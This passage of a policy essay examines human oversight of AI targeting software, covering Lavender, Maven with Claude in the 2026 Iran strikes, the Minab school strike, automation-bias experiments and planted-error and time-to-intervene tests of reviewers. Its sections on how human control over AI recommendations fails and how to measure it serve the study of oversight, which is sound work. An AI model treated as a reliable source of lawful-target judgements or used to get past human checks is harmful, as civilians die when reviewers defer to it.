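The screen may not show how uncertain the nominations are. Suppose the software marks 90 of the 100 fighters and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other 9,900 men, or 495. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 men on the list are then fighters. Yet the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 95 per cent of the district's men correctly. An officer who took that figure as the chance that a listed man is a fighter would greatly overestimate it.

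Staff who compile ten files a week by hand know the files well by the time they ask for approval. The software delivers 585 names in an afternoon, and the officer who must decide on each one has no more hours than before. With less time for each name, the officer relies more on the score, and automation bias increases that reliance. Each approval can also mislead the next reviewer, who sees a target that a colleague has already validated. The log will record 585 human decisions, although for most of them the officer only checked the name for a few seconds and found nothing wrong.

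### Israel's systems in Gaza

In late 2023 and early 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call described three Israeli systems in reports that Amoroso and colleagues rely on. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, at one point as many as 37,000. "Where's Daddy?" alerted staff when a marked man entered his family home. One of the intelligence officers the magazines quoted said he used his twenty seconds per name mainly to check that the target was male. The officers said the error rate of about 10 per cent came from a sample that staff had checked by hand before the army approved wide use of Lavender's output.

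In a reply that the Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom soldiers may attack. It also said that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The statement contradicts the officers about what Lavender is. Its response about the reviews is less direct, because a directive that requires independent examination does not show how long anyone spent on one. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders without privileged access will find it difficult to identify the precise role of such software in a particular use of force. A drafter does not have to decide whether Lavender is AI, because if staff treat its output as a list of suspected fighters, they need to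 check each name just as carefully when a database query produced it.

### Maven and the strikes on Iran

The US government and its contractors have disclosed more about the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for targeting. Palantir is the main contractor for the system, which grew out of Project Maven, an effort begun in 2017 to sort drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The version that US forces used in the Middle East in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. Its models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live footage. In the same program, a user can select a target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

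In late 2024 the platform gained a large language model, Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. As Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or senior commanders and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack it can process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. According to Guardian and Washington Post reports summarised by The Decoder, a technology news site, the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The legal evaluation is the most worrying function, because the law leaves that judgement to the officer, and the system can supply a justification before the officer has made it.

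American forces used Maven in the attacks on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, he added that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Claude's role in the strikes is known mainly through journalists' sources. Air Force Times' accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data published in 2024, before the war.

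| Reported figure | Origin | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets struck in Iran in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven | CSIS | How many of them the software nominated |
| More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | White House, cited by Klare | How long anyone reviewed each one |
| Hundreds of targets suggested and ranked | Washington Post, cited by The Decoder | How many suggestions people rejected |
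| About 20 staff matching a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 | Assessment of US Army exercises in 2023–2024, cited by CSIS | Whether their checks were as thorough |
| Maven identifies about 60 per cent of objects correctly, analysts 84 per cent; Maven falls below 30 per cent in bad conditions | Pentagon data, cited by Air Force Times | How later versions perform |
| 37,000 people marked by Lavender, about 20 seconds per review, about 10 per cent wrong | Unnamed Israeli officers, in +972 and Local Call | How typical the short reviews were |

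None of these sources reports how long it took to review targets in Iran. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that is the rate of attack, and planners had selected targets before the war began. Critics who infer hasty review from the number of strikes alone are therefore guessing. A later article in The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure may be the number of targets forces struck rather than the number the software suggested.

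The accuracy figures measure how often a model or an analyst recognises an object, but recognising an object does not establish that it is a lawful target. Either could correctly identify a two-storey building and be wrong about who is inside.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children.

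The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016 and later gained public entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Office of Senator Tim Kaine complained to the defence secretary that the department had kept revalidating a school as a military target. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the site was entered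 into Maven with its old classification and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

The Pentagon had not released its investigation when officials involved in it described the findings to reporters in September. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they blamed outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts in civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds, citing Bloomberg, that some staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Los Angeles Times, NDTV and Hindustan Times accounts overlap so closely that they should count as one piece of evidence.

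Other officials blamed people. Klare cites a New York Times report from March in which they called new technology an unlikely cause, and former military officials said the same in Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon had built these warnings into its target-development platform.

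In Bloomberg's account, staff wrongly assumed that software would warn them, while in CNN's, the software did give a warning and their superiors went ahead anyway. Both accounts could be true of different people using different programs, but whoever drafts the requirements needs a different remedy for each. Better warnings would have helped the staff in Bloomberg's account, but a commander who can dismiss a warning without giving a reason will also dismiss a better one.

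The only published official finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly by failing to update its intelligence and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It thought that the attackers relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, but the leaked Pentagon findings do not mention this intelligence. According to both accounts, nobody verified the target adequately.

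No public evidence shows that software chose the school by itself. More likely, an old label entered a fast process, and people who could have looked at the building trusted earlier reviews or the software instead. The Decoder explains that US doctrine allows but does not require commanders to order "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it here.

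### A staffing calculation

How carefully reviewers can check nominations depends partly on how many the software sends them. Each reviewer has 720 minutes in a 12-hour shift, so four reviewers have 2,880. If the software sends 120 nominations per shift, they have 24 minutes for each one, but only 2.4 minutes if it sends 1,200. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, the four reviewers can handle 2,880 ÷ 15 = 192 nominations per shift, and 1,200 nominations would need 1,200 × 15 ÷ 720 = 25 reviewers.

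These figures leave out time for meals, rest and briefing the next shift. If each reviewer spends two hours on these, the four can check only 160 nominations, and checking 1,200 would take 30 reviewers.

Suppose also that one nomination in ten is wrong, that a 15-minute check catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, and that a 2.4-minute check catches 30 per cent. Four reviewers who hurry through all 1,200 nominations will approve 84 of the 120 wrong ones. If they instead give only 192 nominations the 15-minute check, they will approve about two wrong ones. Twenty-five reviewers who give all 1,200 the 15-minute check will approve 12. Having few reviewers check many targets therefore means approving dozens of additional wrongful attacks.

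By the same arithmetic, if Lavender marked 37,000 people, as reported, checking each for 15 minutes would take 9,250 hours, or about a month for 25 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, four reviewers could finish during their fifth shift. In Iran, the reported 13,000 targets in 38 days average 342 a day, and checking each for 15 minutes would require just over seven reviewers on the same shifts. More targets were presumably nominated than struck, so seven is a minimum.

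Fifteen minutes is an assumption, and probably too short for a building like the school, where a reviewer would have had to request a recent image and search other databases. At three hours per target, keeping up with the Iranian average would take 86 reviewers. That still seems few for a campaign of this size, although they would need scarce skills. The Pentagon had instead cut the staff who look for civilian sites, and according to the Los Angeles Times, those who remained never reviewed the school.

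### Candidate rules and what they cost in speed

This calculation is a reason to cap approvals. If *R* reviewers each have *T* minutes in a shift, and a proper check takes *c* minutes, they may approve at most *RT ÷ c* nominations. For the four reviewers the cap is 192, and the other 1,008 nominations would have to wait or go unused. Of all the rules, this one slows targeting the most when staff are short and the least when they are not. The cap covers only approvals because analysts can lawfully use unchecked nominations as leads.

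A commander could get around the cap by declaring that a proper check takes only two minutes, so someone outside the operation has to set *c*, preferably from timed trials, with a longer time for a man in his home than for an active radar. A rigid cap could also prevent a unit under rocket fire from striking back. The rule could let a commander exceed the cap to respond to an attack in progress, as long as he or she records the reason, but it should not allow this for a target list that planners prepared before a war.

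Reviewers also need access to the underlying evidence, including its date and the source of each label. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery at Minab was seven years old, which this access would have revealed. It would not have revealed the analyst's 2019 note, which was in a separate tool, so the software should also list the relevant databases it did not search. Opening the evidence is already a large part of the 15 minutes, so this rule adds little time to a proper check, though it slows armies that have been approving targets from summaries. A reviewer may lack the clearance to see an intercepted call, in which case someone with clearance would have to do that part of the check.

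Displaying uncertainty takes reviewers almost no time. In the district with 100 fighters, the screen would show that about 15 per cent of such nominations are correct. Engineers would first have to measure that figure in conditions like those of the operation, which may delay a system's introduction by months. Minab suggests that a display is not enough when the evidence is old. A stronger rule would block approval until someone had confirmed that the intelligence was still valid. If the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, the attacker loses little by waiting a day for a new satellite image. A mobile launcher may be gone within the hour, but the evidence that located it should be recent anyway.

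Independent confirmation means that a reviewer supports the nomination with evidence the software did not use, ideally before seeing the software's score. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 per cent. If both consult the same outdated database, the second check adds nothing, as seems to have happened when staff repeatedly revalidated the school. A full second check would halve the team's capacity from 192 to 96. A drafter might require a second check only for people and for buildings civilians could be using, and let one reviewer clear a warship.

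Armies should also keep records of rejected nominations, with the reason and the time spent. Without them, nobody can calculate how often the software is wrong or notice that a reviewer has approved 1,000 nominations in a row. If rejecting takes a paragraph and approving takes a click, tired reviewers will approve, so both should require the same effort. A one-minute entry for every nomination would reduce the number the team can review from 192 to 180. But the records help only if people can use them. One of Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" its investigation of the school, and others said that the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid mistakes.

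Large language models need their own limits. Their output can present an invented fact as fluently as a true one, and it may change when the user rephrases the question. A rule could allow models to be used for searching and summarising documents if every factual statement links to its source. It could also forbid staff to rely on a model's assessment that an attack is lawful, and require the legal adviser to record a conclusion before opening any text drafted by a model. CSIS cites an anonymous official who claimed that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but nobody has published the measurements behind this claim. These limits would reduce that gain, though much of the time saved may come from searching and summarising, which the rule would still allow.

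A clause that combined these requirements might read:

> The state shall not approve more nominations than its reviewers can properly check. Reviewers shall see the evidence for each nomination, its date and source, and a measured estimate of how often such nominations are wrong. No one shall approve an attack on a person, or on a building that civilians may be using, until a reviewer has confirmed the nomination from evidence the software did not use. The state shall record every approval and rejection and the reasons for it. No one shall rely on a language model's opinion that an attack is lawful.

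The clause would have required someone to look again at the school in Minab. Officers could still have broken it, just as they reportedly bypassed the existing warnings. "Properly check" is also as vague as "context-appropriate" unless the state publishes how much time it allows for a check, or at least gives that figure to an inspector.

Amoroso and colleagues propose similar requirements under the heading of extended human control. Their requirements concern what the person must be able to do, whereas most of the requirements here can be checked against a staff roster or a log.

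### Whether such software protects civilians

Opponents of strict rules argue that slowing the software down could lead to civilian deaths, because people also perform poorly without it. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, staff could spend far more time checking whether a building is still a military base.

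Some tools could protect civilians directly. Hindustan Times reports that after the attack on the school, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps. Software that can only flag problems with a proposed target is much less dangerous than software that proposes targets. If it raises a false alarm, the army loses time or a target. It could still do harm if reviewers assumed a target was safe to attack because the software had raised no alarm, which is close to the mistake Maven's users reportedly made.

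There is little evidence that targeting software has reduced civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American uses of military AI in Somalia for Airwars and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction. In his version for The Intercept, Shabibi adds that there is no evidence that it made targeting more accurate. The software did not necessarily cause the increase, since an air force may also have carried out more strikes or relaxed its rules in the same years. But given this finding, those who claim that the software reduces civilian harm should have to provide evidence for it.

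The benefit depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If 20 people can match a cell of 2,000, as they did in the exercise, an army could use some of the other 1,980 to check the results rather than to generate more targets.

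### A moratorium or narrower rules

*When algorithms go to war*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, calls for a moratorium. States would stop using AI systems "for the use of force, for example in decision support systems", until they had agreed the necessary international rules and put effective safeguards in place, and companies would stop supplying such systems in the meantime. PAX separately asks states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons without delay, so it treats the two kinds of system as equally urgent but does not expect one text to cover both.

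One advantage of a moratorium is that armies must show their safeguards work before they use the software. Without one, the evidence comes after attacks, and perhaps not even then. More than four months after the Minab attack, Congress was still asking for the Pentagon's findings. A moratorium is also easier to check than a cap on approvals, because an inspector who finds the software running needs no roster or log to establish a breach.

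However, PAX's wording is so broad that, read literally, it would also stop the tools that look for schools on target lists. It gives no test for when safeguards are effective, so a government could declare the condition met at any time or never. The states with the most advanced systems are also the least likely to join, because they have just used those systems in a war. A pause limited to software that nominates people from patterns in their behaviour would be easier to defend. Such software carries the greatest risk of false nominations, as the district of 10,000 men shows, and its results are the hardest for a reviewer to confirm. This narrower pause would not have protected the school, because the database listed it as a building on a base.

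Armed forces raise the opposite objection, that special rules would burden ordinary staff software. A headquarters could not function if officers had to log reasons for every map search or get a second opinion on each spreadsheet. Most of this burden disappears if the rules have the same scope as the duty of judgement, which excludes such work. Some remains because armies no longer keep their targeting tools in a separate program. Maven, for example, also shows where friendly units are and helps staff decide which documents they may share with allies. Rules that covered the whole product would regulate its document library as strictly as its target list.

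The rules should therefore apply from the moment someone places an output on a target list, whatever program it came from. An officer who uses Maven to add an enemy fuel depot to the list would have to follow all of them, while one who uses it to find a fuel depot for a convoy would have no extra duties. The rules would also cover ordinary software when it contributes to an attack. A translation program would not need a license, but if a translated phone call is the evidence against a man, the reviewer must be able to hear the recording or ask someone who speaks the language.

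It also makes the rules on evidence apply whatever technique a system uses. The Minab case suggests they should, because the old label came from a target database that the Pentagon built in the 1980s and that staff still update largely by hand. Rules limited to AI would have covered Maven's recommendation but not that database.

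## Testing whether people really exercise judgement

Staff rosters and logs show that people had the means to exercise judgement, but a test is needed to find out whether they use them. Reviewers who have all the evidence and 15 minutes for each target nomination may still approve nearly everything, and a weapon's supervisor who has a working abort button may never press it in time.

A reviewer has to notice a wrong recommendation, while a supervisor has to foresee what a weapon will do and stop it in time. Prescribing one test for every system would make the rule simplest, but that test might not suit both jobs. Experiments have mostly studied tasks close to the reviewer's. Much of the evidence about supervisors comes from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic firing for decades.

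### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In China and Russia they sampled only city dwellers. Participants had to use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, all partly obscured. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from what the researchers called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

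The main measure was how often people changed their answers. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, a short course on AI could leave a reviewer more trusting of it than no course would. But they compared different people rather than following anyone through a course, and the gap between 20 and 25 per cent is modest.

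Changing an answer is also not always an error, since good advice can lead someone to drop a wrong answer. The participants found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser, so some of the switching was probably sensible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the researchers measured errors. They used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture, and counted how often people abandoned their own answer for a wrong one from the AI. Cadets did so in 3.9 per cent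 of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model and estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. This is somewhat encouraging for armed forces, because a good reviewer should trust a well-tested system more than an untested one.

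The experiment cannot show that military education made the difference, as Kahn and colleagues accept. The comparison group came from nine countries, took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and had twice the proportion of women. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the researchers invited completed the survey. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice aircraft right against the comparison group's 52 per cent. The model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but not for every other difference between the two groups.

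The experiment also can't show how often an officer at a headquarters would approve a false nomination. The cadets made up their own minds before they saw any advice, but a reviewer usually starts from the software's suggestion. The measure also misses cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI, because they had no answer to change. About half the advice was wrong, a far higher error rate than an army would knowingly accept, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with an erratic one. The whole survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes, whereas a reviewer may be ten hours into a shift with a commander waiting for more targets. Most of these differences suggest that the experiment understates the problem, though real stakes might make officers more careful than volunteers earning a few bonus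 points.

### The Patriot and Aegis shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait, killing both crew members (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe identification equipment was one of several contributing causes. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

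The Patriot crew's job was therefore to review a classification, and they had some time to do it. They needed to doubt the classification but did not. According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US investigators found no negligence because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew would thus have passed a test of whether they followed procedures.

The same system later shot down an American F-18 and killed its pilot, for a different reason. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes what happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered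 them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, this order caused it to fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

That officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the mode would do. Practice at spotting false tracks might have helped, but the fatal mistake was about what the system would do next. An examiner could have exposed it by asking what happens when a launcher in automatic mode returns to ready. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

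In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the sailors mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and concluded that it was descending towards them when it was climbing. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had the correct data. *Tragedy Without Blame*, a commentary in the same newspaper, adds that the data were on the crew's screens and that the crew of at least one other American ship nearby read them correctly.

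| Shootdown | What the system indicated | What people did | What they failed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A hostile missile, wrongly | Fired in self-defence | Doubt a wrong classification |
| F-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile, wrongly | Brought launchers to ready | Foresee that the system would then fire |
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, correctly | Reported a descending fighter and fired | Use correct information |

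Accounts differ on whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, says it did. But Admiral Crowe, who presented the official findings, said that the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" even if a crewman had not reported a military identification signal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. It is safer to say that the crew misread the aircraft's altitude and speed than that they overruled a correct identification by Aegis.

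The CSET study compares how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis, two systems with very similar functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues at CSET, the battery was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a training manual warned them that the identification equipment might fail.

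This comparison is a good reason to test whole units, with their usual orders and staffing, as well as individual operators. It does not show that the Navy's way is safer. Each service has had at least one disaster, their missions differ, and the manual dates from 1991, so its caution may partly reflect what the Navy learned from the Vincennes. The Patriot record also has too few cases to estimate an error rate. Hawley counts 11 engagements in the 2003 war, two of them against friendly aircraft.

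The record is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Hawley reports that the Army now teaches operators to question the Patriot's classifications. Yet in trials of software upgrades, crews still make mistakes like those of 2003, particularly in unscripted situations they have not trained for. In 1988 congressional auditors complained that the Navy's trials of Aegis lacked realistic stress, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported soon after the shootdown. The other difficulty is the long periods of inactivity, which an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An hour-long trial that the crew is warned about leaves out the boredom, so it provides little evidence of whether anyone would be paying attention in a real emergency.

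### A planted-error test for reviewers

Suppose software sends a team 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong. (The figures in this test and the next are invented.) A team that catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones lets 20 through, and a team that catches 30 per cent lets 70 through. The log contains 1,000 reviews in both cases.

Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which nominations are wrong, and during a war often nobody knows until after the attack. Trainers can get round this by taking old nominations that staff have verified and planting errors in some of them. They might substitute an image from seven years earlier, remove a note that a building has become a clinic, or attach one man's phone records to another man's name. Reviewers then work through the whole set as they would on an ordinary shift. The exercise should run on a system with no connection to the real target list,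 so that approving a false target can harm nobody.

If a team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 80 per cent, but luck affects this score. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. Among the 1,000 nominations, the team might therefore let through between 11 and 33 wrong ones. If a rule required the whole interval to lie above 80 per cent, the team would have to catch at least 46 of the 50. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 74 and 85 per cent.

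Larger trials take time, because planted errors have to be about as rare as real ones. Reviewers who find a fault in every second file will soon look for faults everywhere. If one nomination in ten is false, a trial with 50 planted errors needs 500 nominations. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 125 hours, or roughly one long shift for ten people. A trial with 200 errors would take 500 hours, and an army that plans to attack thousands of targets can spare the time for either.

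The interval also assumes that the team catches or misses each error independently. If all ten missed errors were outdated images, the team could score 80 per cent and still miss nearly every military building that had since become a school. Inspectors therefore need the results for each type of error. In her article for the Lieber Institute, Greipl doubts that more time to examine an output will be enough to reveal errors that rest on assumptions people share with the developers. Trainers should plant such errors too, and people from outside the unit should write them, since the unit's own staff may not see what is wrong.

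### Why override rates mislead

An army can calculate its override rate, the share of nominations that reviewers reject, from logs it already keeps. But the rate is a poor substitute for a trial, because teams that review very differently can have the same rate. The table shows five teams that each receive the 1,000 nominations.

| Team | Wrong nominations rejected, of 100 | Correct nominations rejected, of 900 | Override rate | Wrong targets among those approved |
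|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 45 | 12.5% | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| Suspicious | 80 | 450 | 53% | 20 of 470 (4.3%) |
| Hasty | 30 | 0 | 3% | 70 of 970 (7.2%) |
| Rejects 8% at random | 8 | 72 | 8% | 92 of 920 (10%) |
| Rejects 80% at random | 80 | 720 | 80% | 20 of 200 (10%) |

The team that rejects 8 per cent at random has a higher override rate than the hasty team but lets more errors through. The rate also depends on how accurate the software is. If engineers improved it until only 10 nominations in 1,000 were wrong, a team that still caught 80 per cent of the errors and rejected nothing else would have an override rate of 0.8 per cent, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that its members were approving nominations without checking them. A rate close to zero is still a warning if other evidence shows that the software often errs.

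The last row of the table shows why a trial must also count the correct nominations that reviewers reject. A team that throws out four nominations in five without reading them catches 80 per cent of the errors, and a team that rejects everything catches them all. An inspector can check for this by subtracting the share of correct nominations rejected from the share of wrong ones rejected. The careful team scores 80 − 5 = 75 points, the suspicious team scores 80 − 50 = 30, and both random teams score zero.

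Rejecting a lawful target sometimes harms nobody, but it can also endanger civilians. A rocket launcher that a reviewer wrongly rejects may fire on a town that evening, and commanders will look for ways around reviewers who discard half of their good intelligence. If software correctly warns that a proposed target is a hospital, a reviewer who dismisses the warning endangers civilians. The Vincennes crew made a mistake of this kind when they disregarded accurate readings. Still, rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one do not deserve equal weight. For attacks on homes, a rule could require reviewers to catch a high share of wrong outputs while allowing a fair number of wrong rejections.

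Wrong rejections are also hard to measure. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. Since only about half the advice was correct, that would mean people rejected nearly all the correct advice. The figure seems to include participants whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it. A trial of reviewers should avoid this problem by recording each person's conclusion before and after seeing the software's output, at least for a sample of nominations.

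### A time-to-intervene test for supervisors

A supervisor who catches every planted error in a file may still be too slow to stop a weapon in flight. Suppose a loitering munition shows the supervisor its target 12 seconds before impact. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice the image and 6 to judge it, and the abort command takes another 3 to send and take effect. The total is 14 seconds, so the weapon strikes 2 seconds too early for the abort to stop it. If a trained person can't complete these steps any faster, the override cannot work, even if the manual lists it as a safeguard.

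If these times are averages, some interventions will succeed. For example, if the total time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 14 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, supervisors will stop the weapon in time on about 25 per cent of occasions with 12 seconds' warning, 63 per cent with 15 seconds and 95 per cent with 19 seconds. A warning equal to the average response time will be too short half the time.

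With more warning, the supervisor first has to judge the target from farther away. A munition diving at 50 metres per second is 600 metres from its target with 12 seconds left and 950 metres away with 19. The camera shows less detail at the greater distance, so the supervisor may need longer to tell a farm lorry from a rocket launcher. Trials therefore have to use the images that the weapon transmits. They also have to include the delay on the radio link, since a 2-second delay would undo much of the gain from the earlier warning.

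Adding a second weapon can leave a supervisor too little time to judge each target. Suppose each weapon gives 20 seconds' warning and the supervisor needs 14 seconds per target. If the second target appears 4 seconds after the first, the supervisor will be busy with the first for another 10 seconds and have only 10 left for the second. Passing a test with one weapon therefore doesn't show that a supervisor can handle two, and an army should test people with the largest number it intends to give them.

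As with the reviewers, testers should penalize supervisors both for missing wrongful attacks and for stopping lawful ones. Otherwise, a supervisor who aborts every attack would get a perfect score. Some runs should show a lawful target, and most should show nothing that calls for action. The dangerous case should come without warning, late in a long watch. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to stay vigilant over a system that nearly always works. If so, many supervisors who would pass a short trial will fail a realistic one, and it is better to learn that in an exercise than in combat.

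The timing test does not cover the mistake that destroyed the F-18, so an officer who activates a weapon should also be tested on predicting what it will do. Examiners could describe 40 situations, ask the officer what the weapon will do in each, and compare the answers with simulator results. The situations might include snow, a second radar, a lost radio link or a change of mode. If the weapon correctly holds fire in 36 of the 40, an officer who always answers "it will hold fire" scores 90 per cent without understanding the weapon. Examiners should therefore report results separately for the cases in which it attacks, and include enough of those cases to give a meaningful result. The simulator must also reproduce the weapon's faults, or the officer will learn to predict a machine that behaves better than the real one.

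For some weapons, only the foresight test makes sense. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish list the conditions that can rule out live supervision. An enemy may block communications, a defensive system may have to react faster than a person can, there may be too many weapons for the staff to supervise, or the information may be too complex to follow. In these cases, an inspector could not learn from a test of reaction times whether people had set the right limits before launch.

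### Choosing measures and pass marks

Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, also describe six things that people need in order to control an AI system, drawn from earlier NATO research. The six apply equally well to a reviewer and a supervisor. They are the headings in the table, which lists a suggested measure for each job.

| What the person needs | Reviewer of nominations | Supervisor or user of a weapon |
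|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | Share of rejections that superiors reverse | Whether the person may abort without asking permission |
| Ability to change what the system does | Whether a rejected target stays off the list | Share of abort commands that the weapon obeys |
| Time | Catch rate at the real workload | Seconds of warning against seconds needed |
| Understanding of the situation | Planted errors caught, by type | Correct reports of who and what is near the target |
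| Understanding of the system | Estimate of how often nominations are wrong, against the measured rate | Knowledge of what each mode and command does |
| Ability to predict | Conditions in which the person expects a poor list | Predictions that a simulator confirms |

Almost no measure in the second column would work in the third. Even the two measures in the row on time have little in common, because a reviewer given an extra hour can ask for a new image, while a supervisor never has that long. A single test for all systems would have to be as general as the left-hand column, so an army could satisfy it with a questionnaire.

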